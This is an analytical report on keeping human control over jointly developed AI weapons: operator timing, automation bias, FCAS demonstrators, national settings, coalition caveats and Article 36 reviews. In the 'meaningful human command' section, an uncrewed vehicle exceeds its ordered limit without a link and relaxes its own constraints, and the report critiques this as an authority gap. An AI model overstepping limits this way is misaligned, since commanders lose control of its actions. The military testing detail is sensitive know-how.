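Suppose that A and B install the shared system on an uncrewed boat and put its operator ashore. An incoming drone leaves 20 seconds between the first alert and the last moment the boat can usefully fire. The link takes a total of 3 seconds to send the picture ashore and return the operator's answer. The operator needs 12 seconds for a proper check, which involves studying the image, comparing the track with known air traffic and looking for boats underneath. One target therefore takes 15 seconds, leaving 5 to spare.

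If two drones arrive together and the operator checks them in turn, the checks take 3 + 12 + 12 = 27 seconds. In approval mode, the boat does not engage the second drone and may be hit. In veto mode, the boat engages the second drone when the operator is only 5 seconds into the 12-second check. The boat would meet a requirement for a working stop button in both modes, but it would fail a requirement for 12 seconds per target as soon as the testers sent a second drone.

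The number of targets one operator can check is the time available minus the link delay, divided by the time for one check and rounded down. Here 17 ÷ 12 gives one target per operator. A second operator would solve the problem, since both checks could finish after 15 seconds. So would 7 more seconds of warning, which at 50 metres per second means recognising the drones 350 metres farther out. Shortening the check to 8.5 seconds would also work and is probably the cheapest change, but the partners would then need to show that operators do not make more mistakes.

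If 12 seconds is an average rather than a limit, many checks will take longer, and any that takes more than 17 seconds will miss the deadline even for a single drone. The partners should therefore specify how often operators must finish in time, for example in 95 of 100 simulated attacks, and with how many drones at once.

### Whether operators use the time

An operator who has 12 seconds to decide may still accept whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes missing a problem because the software did not report it, and following wrong advice despite evidence against it.

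In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Half had a computer aid that reported problems and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. When it missed a problem, the students with the aid overlooked the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without one who faced the same events. Many also followed wrong advice that the gauges contradicted. Students in a simulator are not trained weapon operators, but the difference is so large that partners should not assume training will remove it.

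Supervising several vehicles adds workload. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people control one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants worked manually, with software that acted only if they consented (approval mode), or with software that acted unless they objected (veto mode). The software's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for others, but nobody told them which. Performance was best in approval mode. The effects on workload were less clear, because they also depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice. With only twelve participants, the study supports testing both modes with real operators but does not show that approval mode is always better.

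People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and the stakes were low, but a partner whose crews have had only a brief introduction to AI may still get worse results from the same screen than one whose crews know AI well.

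These studies used simpler software than partners are now building. Chiou and Lee point out in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that more capable and interactive AI no longer fits the older picture of a person supervising a reliable machine in a well-defined task. Partners would therefore need to test their own operators on their own system. Timing the operators would not show how well they check the system's recommendations, so partners could insert known errors, say ten wrong identifications in every hundred, and count how many the operators catch.

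### The FCAS working group

The FCAS partners have a simulator that could support such a test. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a working group on responsible technology in 2019, with members from the German defence and foreign ministries, universities, campaign groups and churches. The group was mainly German at first, and its minutes for October 2021 record the first Spanish participant, a colonel (FCAS Forum, 2021). The group's proposals are therefore not agreed positions of the partner governments.

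In a white paper for the group, Airbus engineers argued that commanders must be able to set a system's limits in space and time and adjust them to the mission and the rules of engagement. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, also called for human control at key points in the design, either as a decision or as supervision with a chance to intervene. The team tried out a European checklist for trustworthy AI on target-recognition software and found that about 90 per cent of its questions on transparency and accountability applied fully. Such a checklist can show that engineers have overlooked a subject, but it doesn't define what a system must achieve to pass.

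Airbus also commissioned a demonstrator to prepare for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. An early version appears in slides from the FCAS Forum (2021). The software marks a vehicle as an SA-22, a Russian truck-mounted air-defence system, with 87 per cent confidence, and the operator can engage, ignore or review it. According to the slides, the task is difficult because many civilian and friendly military trucks have four axles, like the SA-22's usual carrier, and some countries mount the SA-22 on German trucks.

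In the later version, a drone flies ahead of the main force and films military vehicles among civilian buildings. The user confirms each detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023), in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, added a heatmap showing which parts of the image led the software to its answer. They made it with LIME, a method that alters many copies of an image, records how the software's answer changes and fits a simpler model to the results. If the heatmap highlights the launcher on a truck, the operator has some reason to accept the detection. If it highlights the cab, the software may be reacting to something that civilian vehicles share.

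The demonstrator records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no results from them. Their paper shows that engineers can build such a screen, but it doesn't establish whether the heatmap helps users catch mistakes. The heatmap might even increase automation bias by making a wrong answer look well supported. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, had proposed having users identify vehicles with and without AI support. If the partners added known errors and a version without heatmaps to this test, they could find out whether the heatmap improves users' decisions.

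Koch also wanted the screen to show which sensor had decided the identification, and the simpler rules of engagement to be checked automatically. Military reports already attach numbers to some words. In Koch's example, "possibly" means below 30 per cent, "likely" means 30 to 90 and "probable" means above 90. The SA-22 in the early slides, at 87 per cent, would be "likely". Partners could agree that the system must never propose an attack below a given threshold. They would also need to check that detections marked 87 per cent are correct about 87 times in a hundred, because a recogniser's confidence score often does not match its real success rate.

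The group did not settle what happens when the data link fails. Azzano and colleagues listed this among the open questions, and FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) record communication failure as a particular challenge. For a drone that flies ahead of the pilot, the rule for a lost link may be the most important part of the requirement.

### Meaningful human command

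*Meaningful Human Command*, an Australian proposal, addresses lost communication links. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" suits machines that someone can watch and correct continuously, which an enemy will try to prevent. They would rather treat a capable machine somewhat like a subordinate officer. Many Western armies use "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result within that risk. The machine would similarly choose its own actions within the commander's stated intent and within limits that testers had certified beforehand.

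The paper illustrates this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, with estimates of travel time, the risk of detection and the chance of a breakdown. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment ahead of speed and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. When the vehicle starts raising dust, it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on under its own authority.

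Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, which does not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as the kind of disciplined initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate.

The vehicle probably made the right choice, since waiting could have killed the soldier. But the order was incomplete as a specification because it set a limit of 5 per cent and did not specify what the vehicle should do if it reached that limit without a link. One tester could fail the vehicle for exceeding its authority while another passed it for serving the commander's purpose, and both could cite the same order. One more sentence in the order would prevent this. For example, it could allow the vehicle to add up to 10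 per cent if it had no link and require it to stop and wait beyond that.

The gap would be far more serious in a weapon. A commander can approve a vehicle's detour afterwards or order it back, but approving an attack is no use once the missile has hit. The paper also describes the vehicle relaxing the limits in its orders to achieve the mission. A French authority might well reject this in an armed drone as the kind of self-made rule change that France has renounced, however clearly the commander had stated the intent. Partners could still use the idea if the machine chose only among fallbacks that people had approved beforehand.

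Intent is also difficult to test. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that developers need a form of the commander's intent that machines can process, and that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of a mission. They aim to shape how the machine decides without predicting each action. For partners who have to accept a product, the proposal is more useful where it sets exact limits, such as the 5 per cent, than where it relies on the machine to interpret a purpose.

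### What the measurements leave out

Critics can object that none of these measurements captures moral judgement. An operator can take the full 12 seconds, describe the scene correctly and catch every planted error without considering whether the attack ought to happen. Koch, who favours putting numbers on many rules, accepts part of this objection, arguing that engineers cannot currently translate proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, into an algorithm because it requires someone to weigh unlike things against each other. Responsibility also includes a willingness to act well when the rules conflict or give no answer, which a list of rules by definition cannot specify.

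Thresholds can also hide a moral choice. Suppose partners let a system attack anyone it classifies as a combatant with 98 per cent confidence. Koch points out that such a rule might imply that killing two civilians in a hundred attacks is acceptable. An engineer who enters the figure on a settings page may not realise this.

Measurements can also encourage designers to satisfy the test and ignore its purpose. If the agreement requires operators to spend 12 seconds on each target, a contractor could lock the "approve" button for 12 seconds. Operators who waited and then pressed it would pass the test even if they hadn't assessed the target.

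The main reply is that partners cannot enforce a requirement they have no way to measure. Suppose B's contractor delivers a screen that leaves operators 5 seconds for each target. If the agreement requires only "appropriate human judgment", A has no grounds to refuse the screen. If it instead requires operators to complete a check and catch nine out of ten planted errors in a two-drone attack, the partners can run that attack as a test, and A can refuse the screen if operators fail. No common authority can settle such a dispute, so the partners depend on tests that both accepted before they knew the results.

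This reply is convincing but incomplete. Measurements can show that control is missing, for example when an operator has 5 seconds to complete a check that takes 12, but they cannot show that an operator who had enough time used it to make a moral judgement. Partners should therefore treat passing these tests as necessary for adequate human control, but not as proof of it.

The partners can also set measurable rules to protect an officer's judgement, even though the judgement itself can't be measured. For example, they could require the system to hold fire and alert an officer whenever it detects a fishing boat within 200 metres of where debris might fall. Testers could check that the alert appears and that the officer can see the boat. The officer would still have to decide whether stopping the drone justified the risk to the people fishing. In the 20-second example, the officer would have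 only 5 seconds to decide after the operator's check, so the partners would need earlier warning or would have to accept that the system might not fire in time.

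## One system under several national rules

Once A, B and C put numbers on their requirements, they can see that all but a few entries could be the same on every ship. For example, if an operator stays silent, A wants the system to hold fire, while B wants it to fire at the last useful moment. The partners could apply the strictest partner's rule to everyone, build a common core with national settings, or build separate national versions.

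| Design | A's ship | B's ship | C's ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule for everyone | Approval mode | Approval mode, against B's wishes | Approval mode, even against drones |
| Common core with national settings | Approval setting, with the veto software still on board | Veto setting | Veto for uncrewed targets, approval for the rest |
| Separate national versions | Approval only, with no veto software on board | Veto mode, from B's own team | Both modes, with C's own method of telling crewed from uncrewed |

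### The strictest rule for everyone

Approval is the only mode that all three always permit. A system with only that mode would need just one body of evidence, and captains would not have to ask which mode a neighbouring ship was using. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposes a version of this for jointly built systems. Each system would carry a shared profile of its makers' most restrictive doctrine and follow it in joint missions.

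B may regard approval as too slow against a mass attack. In the earlier example, six of the twelve drones got through, even though they were fairly slow. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 kilometres per hour, according to Justin Bronk in RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, and Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month. At 500 kilometres per hour, a drone would cover the ship's 3 kilometres of warning in 22 seconds. One operator could judge two targets in that time, so B would need six operators to judge twelve. If B has no room for them, it will have helped pay for a system it does not trust to protect its ships.

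It may also be unclear which rule is the strictest. Approval mode is stricter than veto mode because it permits fewer engagements, but some rules can't be ranked this way. If a scouting drone loses its link, A might want it to fly home, while C wants it to ditch at once so that it does not cross a shipping lane unsupervised. A strict rule about when a machine may fire can also leave a crew undefended, which B may consider the greater wrong.

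### Separate national versions

Separate versions would give each navy exactly what its doctrine requires. A's version would contain no veto software, which would also help if states began to classify autonomous weapons by what they can do. C could train its recogniser specifically to tell crewed aircraft from drones.

The partners would lose much of what they gained by working together. Three teams would have to fix the same fault, and each would need its own evidence. The versions would also diverge as each team retrained its own. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* describes a similar concern about software that analyses geographic imagery. If allies develop separate national models, commanders may get contradictory outputs with no clear basis for choosing between them. At sea, A's version might identify a contact as a helicopter while B's identified it as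 a drone, seconds before one of the ships had to fire.

### The argument for national settings

A national setting is a configuration that makes a shared system follow one partner's rules. The F-35 already works partly this way, because laboratories prepare data files for particular partners. Engineers can change the logic that enforces rules of engagement without changing any hardware, according to *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026).

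That flexibility is valuable because doctrine also changes over time, and a partner with a national setting could adopt a new rule without ordering a new weapon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) had found no public evidence by November of whether the Pentagon had done so.

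The case for this design rests on three premises:

1. The partners' doctrines differ over how to use the system, and all of them can accept the same design.
2. Settings can enforce those differences.
3. Engineers can assure the system under each setting.

If all three are true, the partners can share one design and each keep its own doctrine.

### Does doctrine affect only use?

The first premise fits quite well with the disagreement over what the system should do when its operator doesn't respond. A and B can use the same sensors and launcher, and one line of configuration determines whether the system fires or waits.

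It fits C's rule badly because C needs software that can tell crewed from uncrewed targets, and no setting can add that ability if the engineers never built it. A may need longer-range sensors to make approval mode workable. Sofia and colleagues make the same point about human control in general, arguing that operators' means of intervention must appear in the architecture, the screens and the assurance case.

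Doctrine can also enter through the training data, where it is harder to notice. Suppose the partners extend the system to small boats and ask officers to label images as "hostile" or "not hostile". B's officers label any boat hostile if it approaches at more than 30 knots and ignores a warning. A's officers also require a visible weapon. If B supplies 8,000 of the 10,000 images, the recogniser will mostly learn B's definition of "hostile". On A's ship, the approval setting still requires a person to agree, but that person sees a boat marked "hostile" with a high confidence score, and automation bias makes them more likely to agree.

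In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, published an article on how a commander might experience this problem. A partner's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article argues that in practice Australian commanders follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. It doesn't count such cases, so it is better evidence that officers worry about the problem than of how often it occurs.

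The article suggests flagging a recommendation if a partner provided the model, if nobody knows where the training data came from, or if developers recently updated the model. The flag would change the paperwork and the later review without stopping the strike. It would warn A's operator to be careful but would not show which boats A's own officers would have labelled differently.

A better remedy is to label what people can observe. The officers would record "boat, 32 knots, no visible weapon, no answer to radio" instead of "hostile", and each partner's setting would determine which combinations count as hostile. The partners could also have officers from all three navies label the same 1,000 images independently. If they agreed on 940, the other 60 would show where they differed, and testers could report the system's results on those images separately.

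This would move most of the doctrine out of the training data, but someone still has to choose which features to record. If nobody recorded whether the people aboard had their hands up, no national setting could make the system hold fire for that reason.

### Can settings enforce the difference?

A setting can reliably limit where a system fires or how many shots it fires per order. But a setting alone may not make approval mode work, because the screens and timing can suit another mode better.

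Suppose B's engineers design the alerts. B's operators only need to spot an obvious mistake, so the system alerts them 8 seconds before the last useful moment to fire. A wants its operators to spend 12 seconds on each check. When A selects approval mode, the software waits for the operator's approval, as required, but the alert comes too late for a proper check. A countdown labelled "firing in 8 seconds" would also suggest to A's operators that firing is the normal outcome. The common core should therefore give the earliest alert that any partner needs, and each partner should treat its screen layout as part of its national setting.

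People can also change a setting under pressure. A's captain, with twelve drones approaching and veto mode one menu away, may well select it. Putting rules into software is attractive partly because they can be changed quickly. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes giving each AI agent a file of permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can check and enforce. Mavračić's *Boundary Crossing* describes a hypothetical case in which three coalition drones fly under three countries' rules, one of which has changed 47 seconds before they find a possible target. Updating rules "in seconds" is useful when a government has just forbidden a kind of attack, but dangerous if a frightened crew can loosen a rule just as quickly.

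A could require two officers to authorise any change, send a record of each change ashore, or lock the setting before the ship sails. The surest protection is to leave veto mode out of A's copy while keeping the rest of the common core, but A's government then couldn't enable the mode during a war without installing new software. If it thinks it might want veto mode in an emergency, it should decide so beforehand and pay for the tests and training, so that its crew doesn't use the mode for the first time in battle.

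### Can engineers assure every setting?

The number of combinations grows quickly. A system with four settings (the mode, the area, the number of engagements and the response to a lost link), each with three possible values, has 81 combinations. Supporting a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent takes roughly 300 runs without a failure. Testing every combination that many times would take 24,300 runs, or 169 days around the clock at ten minutes each. A fifth setting with three values would triple the total. Simulators can run many tests at once, but a firing range cannot, and an update may make some of the results out of date.

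The partners could allow only four of the 81 combinations, one for each country and one for joint missions, and program the system to refuse the rest. Testing those four would take 1,200 runs. Sofia and colleagues recommend this kind of control, in which engineers work out which combinations are valid and send each update only to systems that meet its conditions.

Testers can also save work by testing shared functions once. If the launcher's safety stop works the same way under every setting, it doesn't need separate tests for A, B and C. But testers have to check that the setting doesn't affect the function. In veto mode, the system waits until the last useful moment, so it has more images of a closer target than in approval mode, where the operator decides earlier. The same recogniser may therefore make more mistakes in approval mode, and a test at close range would not reveal them. Sofia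 and colleagues accept reusing test scenarios only where the original assumptions still hold.

If the partners want to keep more combinations available, testers can test nine of the 81, chosen so that every pair of values from different settings appears together at least once. That would take 2,700 runs and should expose many faults that arise when two settings interact. It could miss a fault that needs three particular values, so it helps find problems but does not assure the safety of the 72 untested combinations.

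These methods probably make national settings affordable, although defence engineers still have to show that they can retest only the parts of a system that a change affects. Sofia and colleagues expect the first demonstrations between 2027 and 2029, which may be too late for the first AUKUS undersea payloads. For ships that fight alone, a common core with a few fixed combinations is still the best of the three designs. It doesn't give B a mode that B thinks inadequate, and it avoids most of the duplicated work of separate versions. But it needs factual labels and early alerts, which the partners must agree on at the design stage.

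### When the ships fight together

National settings are much less helpful when two countries take part in the same engagement. Suppose twelve drones attack A's ship, and B's ship is close enough to defend it in veto mode. B's setting lets B's launcher fire, but it does not determine whether A's captain may ask for that help knowing that nobody will look at some of the targets. B could mistakenly shoot down a helicopter bringing a wounded sailor to A's ship. If A refuses the help, its crew may die because of a rule that A wrote for its own weapons.

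A's sensor might also cue B's interceptor, meaning that A detects a target and sends its position to B, whose system fires. A's approval setting controls only A's launcher, which isn't used, so A can help with an attack that no person approved. A's government will want to know whether A would be legally responsible for assisting before it connects the ships.

C could have a worse problem if it receives targets from B. B uses veto mode against everything, so it had little reason to measure how often its system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, which is the error that matters most to C. If B sends a light aeroplane marked "drone" and C's system accepts the label, C's system will fire without asking anyone, even though both systems followed their settings correctly.

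The three AUKUS navies have shown that they can control one another's autonomous systems, according to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026). In February 2026, more than 200 of their personnel tested about thirty new autonomous capabilities in Australia, including a live strike by a one-way attack weapon. If an officer from A controlled a vehicle with B's settings, the officer would be able to select a mode that A forbids.

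The US Air Force treats compliance with several countries' rules as an unsolved problem. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists a research question from Air Force headquarters about how forces that combine different countries' sensors, decision-makers and weapons can respect each country's rules of engagement, and what legally defines an autonomous system's "nationality".

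### How NATO handles national caveats

Governments already restrict what the forces they contribute to a coalition may do, for example by banning attacks outside a certain area. These restrictions are called operational caveats, and domestic politics often shapes them. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* notes that coalition members frequently discover their disagreements only after fighting begins. Besides weapons, caveats can cover information, such as whether a partner will share critical intelligence (War Room, the US Army War College's journal, 2026).

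NATO's air patrols over the Baltic states show how allies handle such limits. In an older interview in Air Force Magazine's *Providing a Clear Message*, a German general said the patrol jets could not engage an aircraft unless they first returned to national command. In July 2026 the allies agreed to turn the patrols into an air defence mission and give NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe the authority to engage, according to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. By then the mission had opened fire only twice in 22 years, when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia in May and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia in June. NATO's *Secretary General and Lithuanian Prime Minister discuss eastern flank defence* (2026) records that Italian jets shot down a third over Lithuania in September.

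Even under the new arrangement, governments may attach caveats to the use of their own jets, so a single commander can order an engagement that only some countries' aircraft are allowed to carry out. The allies also disagree about where to fight. After three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, acknowledged that members had still not agreed whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine (B.T., *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine*, 2026).

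The jets in these cases had pilots, who can hear about a caveat over the radio and ask what it means. An automated interceptor needs the caveat in a form its software can apply.

### Caveats that software can read

In Geopolitical Monitor's proposal, each country would file a machine-readable profile of the levels of autonomy it permits and the legal basis for each. Software would find the most cautious level that every member of a mission accepts, called the "coalition floor", and recalculate it when a country joined, left or changed its profile. For a mission by A, B and C, the floor would be approval mode. Without A, the floor would be C's rule, which allows veto mode against uncrewed targets.

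Countries would also sign orders cryptographically. One country's signature could be enough to intercept an incoming threat, while attacking a kind of target the partners had not vetted could require everyone's. This would save time in an emergency but would not resolve the dispute over modes. B could sign for an interception without A, but A's profile would still require a person to approve each target. The partners would have to decide whether B may ignore the floor to defend its own ship from drones, and whether it may do so to defend A's.

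Under the proposal, if the ships lose contact, the software reduces what they may do together, and they need new authorisation once the link returns. This prevents B from gaining more freedom to act by dropping out of contact with A. But an enemy could jam the link to force the whole group into its slowest mode just before a mass attack. B would want an agreed exception for that case, and A would want to know how B's software could tell jamming from an ordinary fault.

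Global Security Review recommends that allies publish the profiles and adopt a common procedure for stopping any coalition system. It also warns that an enemy could test which country's systems fire and which do not, and a detailed public profile would reveal this without any testing. Partners could instead publish general principles and keep the exact limits in a secret file that their systems share.

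Blycha and colleagues would attach rules to the connection between two systems, which suits A's sensor and B's interceptor better than a setting on either ship. Each state's system would have a "legal interlock", a software gate that checks an action against recorded rules. Before the ships connected, an agreement between them would list both states' caveats, and both gates would enforce the same version. A could specify that B may use A's sensor data only for engagements approved by a person. B's system would then have to ask an operator for approval or find the target with its own sensor. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so partners would need to check that the gates work fast enough in an attack.

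Software can apply a caveat exactly and still use wrong information. C's rule about crewed aircraft would fit in one line of a profile but would not correct B's mistaken label. B would have to send evidence of how often it gets that label wrong, or C would have to check the target itself.

A sensible default is to require a shared engagement to satisfy the rules of every country whose sensor, operator or launcher takes part, with written exceptions for ships under attack. The partners should agree on those exceptions early. Mako, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, wants the AUKUS countries to specify when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight, and to do so within the current undersea project rather than later. The partners would also have to test these arrangements. Three countries can pair one country's sensor with another's launcher in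 six ways. At 300 runs per pairing, this would add 1,800 runs to the 1,200 for the four fixed combinations.

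## Legal duties each partner keeps

If partner B's launcher fires on a track from partner A's sensor, each state is responsible for its own part under the treaties that bind it. A programme agreement can divide the legal work, but it cannot transfer one state's duties to another. Each partner must still check that its own forces could use the weapon lawfully and must avoid helping the others break the law.

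### Weapons reviews under Article 36

A weapons review is a state's check on whether it could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a review whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break any international law that applies to that state.

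Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it. All the GCAP and FCAS partners therefore have this duty, but the United States, a member of AUKUS, does not.

A state that buys a finished missile can review it before signing the contract, but a co-developer's duty to review begins when study of the weapon begins. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a review at that stage can be less intensive. An early review is also easier to act on. If C's lawyers conclude that the ship-defence system must tell crewed aircraft from drones, engineers can still choose sensors that make this possible.

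No partner can substitute another's legal review for its own. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons while governments were negotiating the protocol, but the idea won little support. The duty to review weapons stayed with each state. Buchan notes that Britain reviews equipment it wants to acquire even if another state has already reviewed and fielded it. One reason is that the two states may use the weapon differently. A's lawyers might approve the system for approval mode in a cold northern sea, but B would learn little from that about veto mode in a crowded strait.

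The partners can still share one set of test results and write three legal opinions on it. But states usually keep their reviews secret, so B may never learn that A's lawyers approved the system only for certain conditions. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, suggest that states can build confidence by explaining when and against which standards they review weapons, without disclosing the results. Partners in a joint programme need somewhat more, and should at least exchange the conditions their lawyers attach, because one partner's condition may reveal a danger that the others missed.

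### How the United States reviews weapons

The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. Its lawyers still ask much the same question as their allies. Under the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), for example, military lawyers check weapons, including cyber weapons, against U.S. treaty obligations, customary law and domestic law.

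Buchan points out that the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not "means" of warfare in general. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that only recommends targets to an officer would probably count as one. If the AUKUS partners built such software, Australia and Britain would have to review it, but the United States might not have to.

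Goussac and Liivoja base a duty to review on a different rule, Article 1 common to all four Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. They argue that a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can use the system lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan accepts that this rule requires a review before fielding, but considers the duty narrower than Article 36 because it starts later and covers only humanitarian law. The United States has not conceded that it has any such duty, so partners should not design their programme on the assumption that it does.

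American autonomous weapons may need a senior review in addition to the legal review, under the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, the department's General Counsel coordinates the legal review of weapons that go through the senior review.

The directive covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. An armed drone with a working veto mode might therefore need senior approval even if American crews always used it in approval mode. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so an AUKUS undersea vehicle that carried only sensors would fall outside it until someone proposed to arm the vehicle.

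American approval also depends on how American operators are trained. The directive requires training and doctrine that help operators understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, as the Congressional Research Service explains. An ally whose crews train differently cannot assume that the American approval holds for them. The directive may also change more often, since the June 2026 memorandum ordering its update requires yearly reviews afterward, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

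### What a reviewer needs to know about learned software

A lawyer reviewing a shell can ask how accurately it lands and what its fragments do. For learned software, Buchan wants reviewers to understand the training process as well as the test results. On the ship-defence system, C's lawyer would need to know who supplied the images, which aircraft and weather they leave out, and how often the recogniser mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone in each condition. They would also need to know whether the software keeps learning after delivery and how easily an enemy could fool it. Buchan gives the example of an attacker altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport.

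Good test results do not answer all of these questions. If nobody can explain how a recogniser tells civilians from combatants, its record may be, in Buchan's phrase, "more luck than judgement". The companies that build the software often hold the information that could explain it, and Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability and classification among the companies' reasons for withholding it. In a joint programme, the company may also be in another partner's country and need that government's permission to export the data. The state has to do the review even if it cannot get this information.

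Reviewers usually have options between full approval and refusal. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. If the evidence is weaker, the reviewer can restrict the vehicle to defensive use, require direct human control or refuse approval.

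Partners can turn some of these conditions into national settings. If B's lawyers approve veto mode only when visibility exceeds 2 kilometres, the software can block that mode when visibility is lower. Other conditions, such as avoiding attacks where civilian harm would be excessive, still require an officer's judgement.

### When an update or a new setting needs another review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify how much a weapon must change to count as new again. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) proposes borrowing a test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Under this test, a significant change to a weapon requires another review, but a minor one that doesn't alter its operational effects does not. In Buchan's two clear examples, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review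 if engineers modify it to pursue attackers on their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

The partners already apply different tests for when to review a system again. Britain's published policy calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia's guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, which Buchan thinks the treaty does not require. The American directive calls for a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough from those already approved to fall outside that approval.

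Retraining may require a new legal review for one partner but not for another. Suppose an update cuts the recogniser's overall error rate from 4 to 3 per cent but raises the share of crewed aircraft it labels as drones in haze from 1 to 3 per cent. A's lawyers might call the change minor because A's operators check every target. C needs a new review because the drone label removes the need for human approval on its ship, so three times as many crewed aircraft would lose that protection in haze.

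The partners should agree in advance which changes go to every partner's lawyers. These could reasonably include a new type of target, a new source of training data or a worse result in any tested condition. Each government would still decide whether a change required a full review.

A new setting can require a legal review even if no code changes. If A's lawyers considered only approval mode, they need to review the system again before a captain may select veto mode. Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again when its international obligations change, so a binding result from the Geneva talks could require partners to review systems they had already approved.

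Frequent retraining could overwhelm a ministry that spends months on each review. Germany combines reviews of cyber tools with the planning of particular operations, and the Lieber Institute suggests this as a model for AI. This approach would be faster, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to judge complex AI in the field. It would be sensible for ministry experts to review each retrained version and for advisers in the field to check whether a planned mission stays within the approved conditions.

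### Helping another state break the law

A partner that uses its own weapons lawfully can still be responsible for helping another partner use them unlawfully. The main rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law.

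Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that aids or assists another in a wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. According to the commission's commentary, the help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential to it.

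Differences in doctrine alone do not meet these conditions. B breaks no international law by using veto mode, so A does not become responsible under Article 16 just because A's own rules forbid that mode. Even if B shoots down a rescue helicopter, B may have complied with humanitarian law if it took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the helicopter was a drone. If B did comply, A has not assisted a wrongful act. B would probably have acted wrongfully if it had left the system in veto mode when it knew that the recogniser often confused the two.

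Lawyers disagree about whether an assisting state must intend the wrongful conduct or only know about it to be responsible. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary says that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the conduct. The United States also requires intent. In a 2016 speech, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that the supporting state must both know that the other state will use its support unlawfully and intend that use. Harriet Moynihan, in a Chatham House paper of the same year, defended a middle position, under which a state that is virtually certain of the unlawful use counts as intending it.

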